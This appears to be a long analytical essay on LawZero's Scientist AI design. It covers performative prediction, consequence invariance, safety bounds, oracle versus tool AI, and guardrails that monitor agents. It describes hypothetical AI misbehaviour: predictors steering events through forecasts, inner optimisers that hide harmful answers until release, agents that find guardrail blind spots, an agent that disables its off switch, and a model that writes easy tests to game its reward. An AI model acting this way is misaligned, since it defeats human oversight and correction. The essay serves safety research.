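The hardest objection is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. A network may represent something internally that its answers don't reveal. Suppose a model reads a company's books, and its internal activity reflects the fact that they are forged. If it was trained on auditors' verdicts, it may have learned to report what an auditor would conclude. It would then say the books are accurate whenever the forgery was good enough to fool an auditor. Nobody would notice the problem in cases that auditors get right, because the auditor's conclusion is then also the true answer.

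Bengio and colleagues' partial solution is to make the hidden variables in their design sentences in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly. The sentence "the books are forged" means the same in a verified record as in a question about something nobody has observed, and the predictor should carry that meaning over from one to the other. The Explainer also has to state which hidden facts an answer relies on. Those statements affect the predictions, so training penalises an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion.

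Bengio adds that the remaining failures should be safe ones. If one treats the predictor as a classifier that answers true, false or unknown, then with enough data and computation its worst failure is to answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, and its confident answers would still be right. A guardrail that blocks any action it can't confirm as safe would then stop some useful actions but let no dangerous ones through.

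This argument depends on "forged" having the same meaning in the predictor as it has for people. If the word has come to mean "an auditor would call this forged", a confident "false" can be wrong, and the error is no longer on the safe side. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio answered that the meaning of the hidden variables might drift. He said he had arguments against this possibility but couldn't completely rule it out.

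Bengio and colleagues also say they have not fully solved the problem, since a network could hold knowledge that it can't put into words. They argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because a predictor would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm with such knowledge. Their separate safety argument is meant to show that such coordinated errors are unlikely.

### What exists in late 2026

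No one has yet reported training a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve, but they write that they "do not provide a completed algorithm" for it. Their training objective is also a set of conditions that a future method has to meet. Methods for approximating a posterior over theories exist, but as of 2025 researchers had tried them only on short theories in specialised subjects, with networks much smaller than those of the leading models.

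In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experiment and two papers about the Scientist AI design. The experiment tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity. They could, often with perfect accuracy, but the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI.

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article that describes the honest AI system as still being built. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars to develop the system.

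A useful first experiment could use an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one on rewritten data to see whether it becomes safer and more accurate. Researchers could choose a subject where measurements exist and popular opinion is often wrong, such as nutrition, and remove the measurements from the training data, leaving only who claimed what. They could then ask the model factual questions and compare its answers with the measurements. If its answers matched popular opinion wherever that opinion contradicted the measurements, the model would have learned only what people say about the subject, and the factual form would have added nothing.

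## Whether a predictor could come to steer the world

A prediction can change the fact it is about, as when a published forecast of a bank's failure starts a run on the bank. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, uses the term for both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. In such cases, separating facts from opinions doesn't settle what to predict. If training favoured answers because of the changes they cause, the predictor would be an agent that acts through the probabilities it reports.

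### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose depositors panic when the published chance of a bank run is above 50%, which makes a run 98% likely. When the published chance is lower, most of them stay calm and the actual chance of a run is 10%.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 70% | 98% | 0.37 |
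| 98% | 98% | 0.10 |

Forecasts of a 10% and a 98% chance of a bank run are both fixed points, meaning that each would still be accurate after people had read it. But if the predictor's score depends on what happens after the forecast is released, it scores better by giving the 98% forecast and causing the run, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than an uncertain one. This is true even if harming the bank is not one of the predictor's goals.

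*Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two standards for a forecast that affects outcomes. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would score better against the outcomes that the first one produces. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each forecast is scored against the outcomes it would itself produce. In this example, both fixed points are stable but only 98% is optimal, so training for the optimum would favour the forecast that leads to a bank run.

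*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses its own bank run example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. It also proves that the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point. Suppose an event has a 30% chance if the forecast is 30%, and each percentage point change in the forecast moves the real chance by half a point in the same direction. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 0% lowers the real chance to 15% and has an expected penalty of 0.15, so a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty favours a false forecast in this case.

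A better scoring rule helps only in simple cases. With two possible outcomes and a limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues could make the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they liked, but only by using rules that penalize an error near some probabilities vastly more than the same error near others. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and described a simple class of rules that discourages it for yes-or-no forecasts.

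Changing the training procedure works better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a predictor settles on honest forecasts if training holds the outcomes fixed while it adjusts the forecast. In the bank example, if the predictor starts by forecasting a 20% chance of a run, runs happen 10% of the time and its forecast moves to 10%, but if it starts at 60%, runs happen 98% of the time and its forecast moves to 98%. Training doesn't reward the predictor for changing the odds in either case, but the starting forecast still determines how likely a run becomes.

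### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, the government orders social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many.

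Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting what would happen under each policy, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. The forecast affects which policy the government chooses, but not that policy's effects. Ordinary scoring rules can still fail, because a forecaster may score better by persuading the government to choose whichever policy has the more predictable result. Boeken and colleagues avoid this by tying the forecaster's score to how well the decision turns out, or by using a different kind of score that estimates the gap between the forecast and the distribution it produced.

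The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that self-defeating forecasts make accurate economic prediction generally impossible. In the 1950s, other economists proved that an accurate forecast does exist if the public's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, unlike the government's sudden switch at one half. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed how to find calibrated forecasts efficiently even when reactions change suddenly, by letting the forecaster randomise. In the pandemic example, a forecaster who switched at random between 49% and 51% would be right on average, although each individual forecast would be wrong.

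Perdomo also proved that such forecasts can be as bad as possible. A forecast of 50% might be perfectly calibrated only because it turned the event into a coin toss, when a different forecast would have left the event predictable. Calibration is therefore no evidence that a predictor's forecasts haven't influenced events.

### Incentives that training can reveal

A predictor can have an incentive to change the world without training ever responding to that incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a learner that repeatedly predicted two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so the right prediction for each was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round.

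Ordinary training passed the test. Each update used only the error in the current round, so it did not reward the learner for making the next round easier. The experimenters then kept the same measure of success but added an outer loop, which trained many copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loop compared copies after several rounds, when some had already benefited from their own interference, and it could produce high rates of failure on the test.

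The same outer loop made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further in a simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in the news service.

A company could easily create an outer loop by accident. If it released ten versions of a predictor and kept the one with the best record in live use, it would be selecting partly for influence over events, even if training had not rewarded any version for such influence.

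### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring a question-answering system only when nobody sees its answer. Most of the time, the system shuts down with a score of zero, and then people read its answer. Occasionally, a random event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The system can earn points only when its answer has no readers to influence, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. In the bank example, if depositors would stay calm without seeing a prediction, the answer is 10%.

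One test of the design used the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a forecast was made public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without one, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a public forecast, the trained system predicts 6 and the company makes 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true. The system's error fell to zero on forecasts that were kept hidden, but not on public ones, which are the ones people use.

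When a warning describes what would happen if nobody read it, the resulting error is often welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the predictions and so make them false. In the paper's design, answers are hidden only within the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer. For a company planning its budget, though, a forecast that leaves out its own effects is simply wrong.

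The design also needs an automatic process that can check the answer, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also must not ask a second system the same question after the first answer is hidden, because the first system could foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second system's answer.

LawZero uses a different hypothetical. During training, it would ask the predictor only questions of the form "if you were to output this number, how likely would the event be?", for many different numbers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which forecasts have effects, and adding the results to the training data.

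In the bank example, a good predictor would forecast 10% on the assumption that it had published 10%, and 98% on the assumption that it had published 98%. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so the scaffold has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no forecast would be accurate once published, the scaffold can release the one that would be closest.

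Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the least committal forecast about the future, which also gives 10% here. But the two criteria can conflict. If forecasts of 1% and 50% for a riot would both come true, the less committal one is 50%. Somebody has to decide how such a system affects the world, and LawZero's design at least lets people inspect that decision.

### Consequence invariance

LawZero's general rule, consequence invariance, is that training must never favour a predictor for the effects its answers would have. The rule covers the objective, each parameter update and the choice of which version to keep. The predictor can still learn about consequences, and training can penalise it for predicting them inaccurately. If a released forecast causes a bank run, developers may include that event as an ordinary fact in the data for later training, but they may not use it to grade the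 predictor that made the forecast.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule as a symmetry. Imagine shuffling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past alone and keeps every probability under the prior the same. For example, a shuffle might swap heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Each predictor $Q$ then has a shuffled counterpart $\sigma Q$, which treats heads as $Q$ treats tails. The training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if

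$$J(\sigma Q)=J(Q)$$

for every such shuffle $\sigma$, and each training update has to treat the two predictors alike as well. A reward for causing heads would break the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has it, so the target of training favours neither side.

The main illustration is a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor publishes the chance of a step to the right, and any published chance from 25% to 75% becomes the actual chance. A predictor could therefore steer the counter to +5 by publishing 75% whenever the counter is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

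Swapping left and right is an allowed shuffle, so a predictor with the symmetry must push equally hard at −3 and +3, but in opposite directions. Steering to +5 from every position requires pushing right at both, so a predictor with the symmetry cannot do it.

The symmetry still allows steering towards some targets. A predictor could always push the counter back to zero, because that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. For the same reason, it could steer to +5 from the right of zero and to −5 from the left. Bengio and colleagues also describe a version in which the positions form a circle and chance sets the starting point after release. Every position is then equivalent to every other, so the symmetry excludes steering towards any of them.

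Most real harms are more like the zero point than a position on the circle. No shuffle can swap a bank run for its absence, because the prior gives them different probabilities. The symmetry could only compare the run with equally likely events that are interchangeable with it under the prior, and there may be few of those that anyone could describe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such counterparts exist, but do not analyse this further. In the bank example, the informal ban on grading forecasts after release provides most of the protection.

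The requirement also applies to the training procedure, not to each predictor it produces. A symmetrical procedure could produce a predictor that steers to +5, as long as it was equally likely to produce one that steers to −5. So LawZero needs a separate argument that dangerous predictors are unlikely.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues start their argument with a specified harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. They then sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in each band are about equally far from the posterior.

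Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. Let $C$ be the most by which training can multiply the share in a band. Then, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\ \le\ C\times R$$

| Largest share before training ($R$) | Enrichment by training ($C$) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
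| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1, which is no information |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most $C\times R$, so the average over the bands is also at most $C\times R$. Suppose the share before training was one in ten million in a low-loss band and one in a million in a high-loss band, and training multiplies both by 100. If 90% of training runs end in the low-loss band and the rest in the high-loss band, the actual chance of a dangerous predictor is about one in 53,000, while the bound is one in 10,000.

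The bound's usefulness therefore depends on two numbers that nobody knows. $R$ is especially hard to measure for accurate networks, where it matters, because networks with random parameters almost never predict as well as trained ones. Nobody can collect a sample of accurate random networks and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but they accept that finding none would not prove it.

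This count is more careful than the counting arguments about goals because it specifies how to draw the predictors. The drawback is that $C$ then has to cover everything training does.

### Whether harm needs many errors

The first argument that $R$ is small is that serious harm requires many wrong answers that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They say that the calculation is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

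But real errors are often related. A predictor that had wrongly learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in a hundred had this misconception, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be one in a hundred. The effect on users would be the same whether the misconception came from a hidden goal or from poor data.

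A single wrong answer, such as telling a poisoner that a recipe works, can also be enough to cause some harms. Leaving out isolated honest mistakes is reasonable for an argument about hidden goals, but it means the bound doesn't estimate how safe the whole system would be.

Harm can build up without any errors. Suppose a guardrail lets through 1,000 correct answers, each of which raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. If these increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 22,000, turning a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore make a separate assumption that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over its whole period of use. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget and dividing it among its answers.

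### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Their second reason for a small $R$ is geometric. One can picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Only a few dimensions matter for a given harm, and an arrow in a random direction will almost never point mainly along them.

With 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 are harmful, the harmful ones account for 1% of the arrow's squared length on average, and the chance that they account for more than 10% is below $10^{-154}$. With 100 dimensions, of which one is harmful, the average is still 1%, but the chance of exceeding 10% is about one in 800. The chance of a large harmful share therefore depends heavily on the number of independent ways of being wrong, which could be much smaller than the number of possible questions.

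Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary a lot with little change in loss. A subject that training rarely tests would be one such direction. They therefore require training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should help with harms the designers have thought to specify.

### Whether training favours them

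The third premise is that training doesn't greatly increase the dangerous share, so $C$ stays small. Bengio and colleagues' main reason is that consequence invariance removes any signal that directly favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if a feature it responds to, such as the size of the updates, happened to correlate with danger. They suggest comparing predictors with the same loss and checking whether such features predict a harmless stand-in for danger.

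That test seems worth doing, but the premise is demanding. Training is a powerful search that finds networks random sampling would never find, so it would be surprising if it left the proportions of everything else within a band roughly unchanged. But the bound only requires the proportion of dangerous predictors to stay roughly the same, and the rarer they are to begin with, the more enrichment it allows.

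A simpler result does not depend on the premise. As a predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as one built on the posterior itself. This requires accurate predictions and a guardrail that is adequate for an honest predictor, but no assumption about $C$. However, the result holds only in the limit, so it does not guarantee safety for any predictor trained in practice.

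### Inner optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote, describes a way training might favour dangerous networks. A network trained for one objective could come to search for outputs that serve another. Such an inner optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, could be a schemer.

An inner optimiser within a predictor could answer accurately throughout training, then underestimate certain harms after release. This could happen even if the predictor were never rewarded for the consequences of its answers, because training would reward accurate answers whatever the motive behind them. The inner optimiser's training loss could be as low as an honest predictor's.

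Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the bad answers doesn't matter. To do serious harm, an inner optimiser would still need a coordinated pattern of errors on questions about safety, and they argue that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it must give the same answer to the same question before and after release.

But a question can reveal when someone is asking it, for instance by mentioning an event from after training. The reply about rarity doesn't settle much either, because it again depends on the size of $C$. If searching is an efficient way to predict, training will favour networks that search, and networks with aims of their own might become more common too. Cohen and Hutter point out that a hidden agent wastes parameters that could be used for prediction. This counts against the possibility, but they didn't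 consider it conclusive.

### A predictor that models itself

A good predictor has to model the effects of its answers, and critics worry that this is enough to make it an agent. They argue that a powerful system will form hypotheses about itself, and that one trained to predict deceptive people might apply the same patterns to itself. Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an outside intervention. The predictor predicts what would follow if a certain number appeared on the screen, just as it would if someone else had put the number there.

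This does separate knowledge from motive, but self-knowledge would make any accidental preference more effective. A predictor slightly biased towards predictable outcomes could do little harm if it knew nothing of its influence, but much more if it knew which of its forecasts depositors read.

Critics also point out that several theories may fit all the data but disagree about the future, so a predictor could choose whichever theory led to the answers it favoured. The exact posterior prevents this because it averages over the theories with fixed weights. A real predictor only approximates those weights, which leaves it some freedom to favour one theory over another, and people would find it very hard to notice if it did.

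### Collusion between answers

Answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a system that may choose only from a short list of safe answers. Suppose designers are sure that each of the 32 possible five-bit messages is harmless. Two such systems could together send 1,024 combinations of messages, and nobody has checked that all of them are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend scoring each answer and finishing with it before asking the next question, so that neither system can gain from what the other writes.

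The Scientist AI would answer far more questions than that, and it wouldn't need to send itself messages to coordinate its answers. Its answers and its guardrail come from the same network, so one bias could affect both. Bengio and colleagues treat such a shared bias as another coordinated pattern of errors, which their bound is supposed to cover. They leave the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

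Researchers could use the random walk to test much of this with little compute. They could train 1,000 small predictors without grading them on live results, then count how many push the counter towards some position. This would show how often steering arises when nothing rewards it. They could then repeat the training in groups of ten and keep the predictor with the lowest loss in live use from each group. A forecast of 75% has an expected loss of 0.56 per step, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%, so this selection should favour predictors that push hard.

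## Turning a predictor into a useful system

A predictor that never steers anything still affects the world, because people and programs act on its answers. It would be useless if they didn't. Long before language models could answer questions well, researchers were debating whether an AI system that only answers questions could be both useful and safe.

### Oracles and tools

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It examines several ways to control an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with this narrow kind of system.

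Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that researchers were neglecting a simpler option, which he called tool AI. Karnofsky, who then co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software, so they could leave out the action, and the resulting tool would have no reason to trick anyone. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposts this part of the argument, he complains that the oracle paper seems to assume an "agent trapped in a box".

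Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that planning tools have hidden dangers of their own. No planner can examine every possible plan for a hard problem, so the plan it returns depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted. The user often can't check the plan. If the system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will supposedly cure cancer, the user can't verify independently how the protein will fold.

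Scoring the system on how well users understand its predictions creates a different problem. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. The system chose this answer for its effect on the patient, which LawZero's rule of consequence invariance forbids in training. The example is therefore a weaker objection to the Scientist AI than to some other oracles, but the problem of plans that nobody can check still applies.

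### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools economically, because people want results more than advice. Having a person approve each step also slows the system down. If approval takes up half the time of each financial trade, improving the software can't make trading more than twice as fast. In chess, people used to improve on the programs by choosing among their suggested moves, but from around 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the opposing team's human.

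Gwern's less obvious claim is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to compute and which data to learn from. Suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Finding that temperature to within about a degree takes roughly a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if each test halves the remaining range. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in the human games it was trained on.

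Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent can learn when not to act, and it covers capability but not safety.

Progress since 2016 strongly supports the economic argument. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an earlier retrospective, concluded that both sides were fairly wrong because AI had become very general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". AI is no longer extremely non-agentic, since OpenAI's agents now finish nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

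The evidence on whether agency helps learning is more mixed. Language models get much of their knowledge by predicting text they did not choose. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that this kind of training works better than reinforcement learning. But the best AI forecasters are agents too, which suggests that agency helps even when the task is only to predict.

LawZero proposes letting the scaffold choose experiments. A good predictor can estimate how much an experiment would reveal. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If one gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the experiment provides 0.53 bits of information on average. A second experiment, with chances of 60% and 40%, provides only 0.03 bits. The scaffold could choose the first experiment unless the guardrail rated it too dangerous. Karnofsky had proposed something similar,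 a tool that treats its data as fixed and identifies what further data people should collect.

If the predictor's answers determine which experiments people run, though, and the results become training data, it has some influence over the next predictor. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has curated the training data adversarially, and an automatic method for choosing experiments would have to meet that requirement too.

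Some critics argue that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. The usual reply is that it can start from reasonable assumptions, for example that causes come before their effects, and learn from experiments that people and other agents have done. This seems right for well-studied subjects, but somebody still has to do an experiment when existing data can't settle a question.

### Asking how to cure cancer

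The predictor only assesses statements, so it can't directly answer the question "How can cancer be cured?" Something else has to propose plans and query the predictor about each one. Suppose it gives these answers, and all of them are accurate:

| Plan | Chance of a cure within 20 years | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Double the funding for existing research | 15% | 0.001% |
| Use the predictor to choose experiments | 35% | 0.1% |
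| Build an unrestricted agent and tell it to cure cancer | 60% | 20% |

A user who asks only about cures will choose the third plan. *Tools want to become agents* explains why plans like this might often rank highest. The best plan makes the most effective use of available resources, and the AI system is itself an unusually effective resource. This can happen even when the predictor has no hidden goal and answers honestly, because the user's question left out something important.

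The scaffold can also query the predictor about catastrophes and reject any plan with a predicted risk above 1%. In this example, that would leave the second plan as the best. But searching through many plans also tends to find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the scaffold evaluates 100,000 plans, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and this check catches 99.9% of the dangerous ones. Ten would get through, and if dangerous plans are often the most effective, one of them could easily rank first.

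### Whether obedience makes a predictor an agent

In an online discussion of LawZero's 2025 paper, one critic argued that the system is an agent if people plan to do the experiments it suggests or act on its advice in any way. The defenders replied, as with the chess-move classifier, that a predictor's answers depend on what is true and not on their effects, so people who respond to them differently get different outcomes. (This sets aside self-fulfilling forecasts.)

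The reply refutes the claim that acting on a predictor's answers always makes it as dangerous as an agent, but it doesn't show that acting on them is safe. In the critics' best example, someone asks what code to put into a robot and installs it without reading it. That code could itself be a dangerous agent. Gwern points out that drivers who follow navigation apps can make traffic worse for everyone, even though the app is only a tool. People who always carry out the highest-ranked plan have in effect added the step that Karnofsky wanted to leave out. They can still stop following the plans, and an honest predictor won't try to prevent them, but that helps only if they notice the problem in time.

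### Checking the actions of other agents

LawZero intends to use a predictor first to check the actions of agents that people don't trust. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (April 2025), Bengio argued that predicting whether an action will cause harm doesn't require being an agent. He thinks current monitors are either so weak that capable agents will eventually get past them, or agents that might themselves deceive people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. A predictor trained differently would at least be less likely to share the agent's aims.

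Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out one method in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They assume that the guardrail has a list of theories about the world and that one of them, $\tau^*$, is true. Averaging over the theories can hide a danger if the true theory currently looks unlikely. They therefore look for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A theory's weight is its probability given the data so far, $D_n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true theory never falls below a fixed fraction of its starting weight:

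$$P(\tau^*\mid D_n)\ \ge\ \delta\,P(\tau^*)\quad\text{for every }n$$

If the true theory started with a weight of 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, its weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.5%. The guardrail can ignore theories below that level and use the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts.

Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 39% and 1%, and give probabilities of 1%, 2% and 90% that an action will cause harm. The average risk is about 2.3%, which would pass a 5% limit. The cautious guardrail uses the 90% figure and blocks the action. More data should reduce the weight of false theories, so the guardrail can become less strict over time.

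This method has serious practical limits. Nobody knows the true theory's starting weight, or whether the theory is on the list. Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory among a vast number is also hard, and some plausible theory may nearly always predict disaster, in which case the guardrail would block almost everything. The Scientist AI's guardrail instead uses an estimate of the average across theories, which is more practical but less cautious when a theory with little weight turns out to be true.

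If an agent is trained by reinforcement learning on which of its actions the guardrail rejected, it may also learn to find unsafe actions that the guardrail accepts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. He would have the system estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject actions when the estimate is too low. That should help, unless the agent can also find questions for which the reliability estimates are wrong.

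Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their safety argument, so the published result doesn't fully cover LawZero's first planned use. An independent check could still improve on existing monitors, but developers would have to show this by attacking the check in tests.

### Building an agent from a predictor

In his summary of the interview, Wiblin writes that the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI used to be that people want agents and it isn't one. Bengio now believes that a predictor can become a capable agent and remain safe. The scaffold would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates.

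Making these queries one at a time would be slow. If the scaffold evaluated 20 actions, queried the network about success and harm for each, and averaged over ten sets of explanations, it would need 400 estimates for every step. Bengio plans to train the network to propose good actions as well, using records of what happened when various agents acted. The same network would then propose actions and estimate their harm. He considers this an advantage because the developers would control both parts of the training and could prevent the part that proposes actions from exploiting uncertainty in the harm estimates.

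Bengio said the same kind of mathematics would give the agent the same kind of guarantee, an exponentially small probability of achieving a goal that is both difficult and harmful. However, the paper he and his colleagues published three months later proves a result only for the predictor, not for agents built on it.

| Property | Predictor that checks another agent | Agent built from a predictor |
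|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't favour answers for their effects | Applies to the predictor, but not to the agent it checks | Can still apply to the predictions, but the system chooses its actions for their effects |
| Confident errors are rare | Less reliable if the agent searches for errors | Less reliable because planning favours overestimates of success |
| Published safety bound | Does not cover adversarial queries | Does not cover the agent |
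| People can inspect the criteria for a decision | Yes, for the guardrail | Yes, if the scaffold makes the decision; less so if the network has learned to propose actions |

The argument about instrumental goals also applies to the agent as a whole. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it leaves its off switch alone and a 94% chance if it disables the switch. An honest predictor will output both numbers, and a scaffold that selects actions only by their chance of success will disable the switch. The safety goal has to rule out this and any other harmful shortcut. The design still has an advantage over current agents, because an auditor could find the two numbers and the rule that compared them. An agent trained only on results might behave the same way without leaving such a clear record.

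### Cost, speed and misuse

Wiblin suggested that using a Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computing cost, since developers would need to train two equally capable models. Bengio agreed, but thought that a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. A full agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which he expects to cost billions of dollars. LawZero plans to start with models of under 10 billion parameters and to fine-tune larger existing models. Fine-tuning is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee.

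Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be at least as capable as ordinary models, because it would have to assess the steps in its reasoning and would learn what causes what. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio replied that the companies hadn't seen the mathematics yet and were too focused on small improvements to their current methods. That may be true, but only experiments can show whether the approach is competitive. LawZero has already found that many open models lose benchmark performance after any fine-tuning, probably because they had overfitted the benchmarks. This makes a fair comparison harder.

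Speed matters most when systems compete directly. One critic imagines a war in which one army asks its AI where to aim and the other army's AI simply shoots. Automatic checks would be much faster than human approval, but an agent that skipped them would be faster still. An extra minute of prediction hardly matters in fields such as drug research, where a laboratory test may take weeks.

An honest predictor would also give its owner a lot of power. Gwern quotes Bostrom's warning that an oracle could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. Bengio accepts that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent such a loss of control. He wants a coalition of countries to agree to develop AI safely, share its benefits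 and not use it to dominate others, but the technical design can't bring about that agreement.

Another concern is that the Scientist AI will arrive too late. Wiblin used hypothetical numbers to make the case for improving current methods instead. If patching the worst problems cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would reduce the risk by four times as much as a new design that cut the remaining 10% to zero. Bengio replied that people should do both, because even a 1% risk of everyone dying is unacceptable. He also wants a plan that is useful at every stage, beginning with a rough guardrail that allows time to develop something better.

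Both arguments seem reasonable, and Wiblin's numbers don't show that the new design is a waste of money, since it costs a small fraction of what companies already spend. But a good predictor might not change what people do. One critic imagines it reporting an 88.5% chance that a plan for building superintelligent AI will end in disaster. A few developers would stop, but others would never consult it, and some would go ahead because they feared someone more reckless would build it first.

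### Keeping agents but limiting their goals

Other researchers accept that developers will build agents and try to make their goals less dangerous. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change how far ahead reinforcement learning looks. Ordinary training rewards an action partly for what happens later, so it can reinforce the early steps of a plan to cheat. MONA gives each action only its immediate reward, $r_t$, plus an overseer's approval, $a_t$:

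$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_t+a_t$$

The overseer judges how useful the action looks for the future, without waiting for the results. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write easy tests. With MONA, the reward for writing tests did not depend on whether the program later passed them, and the model avoided this form of cheating.

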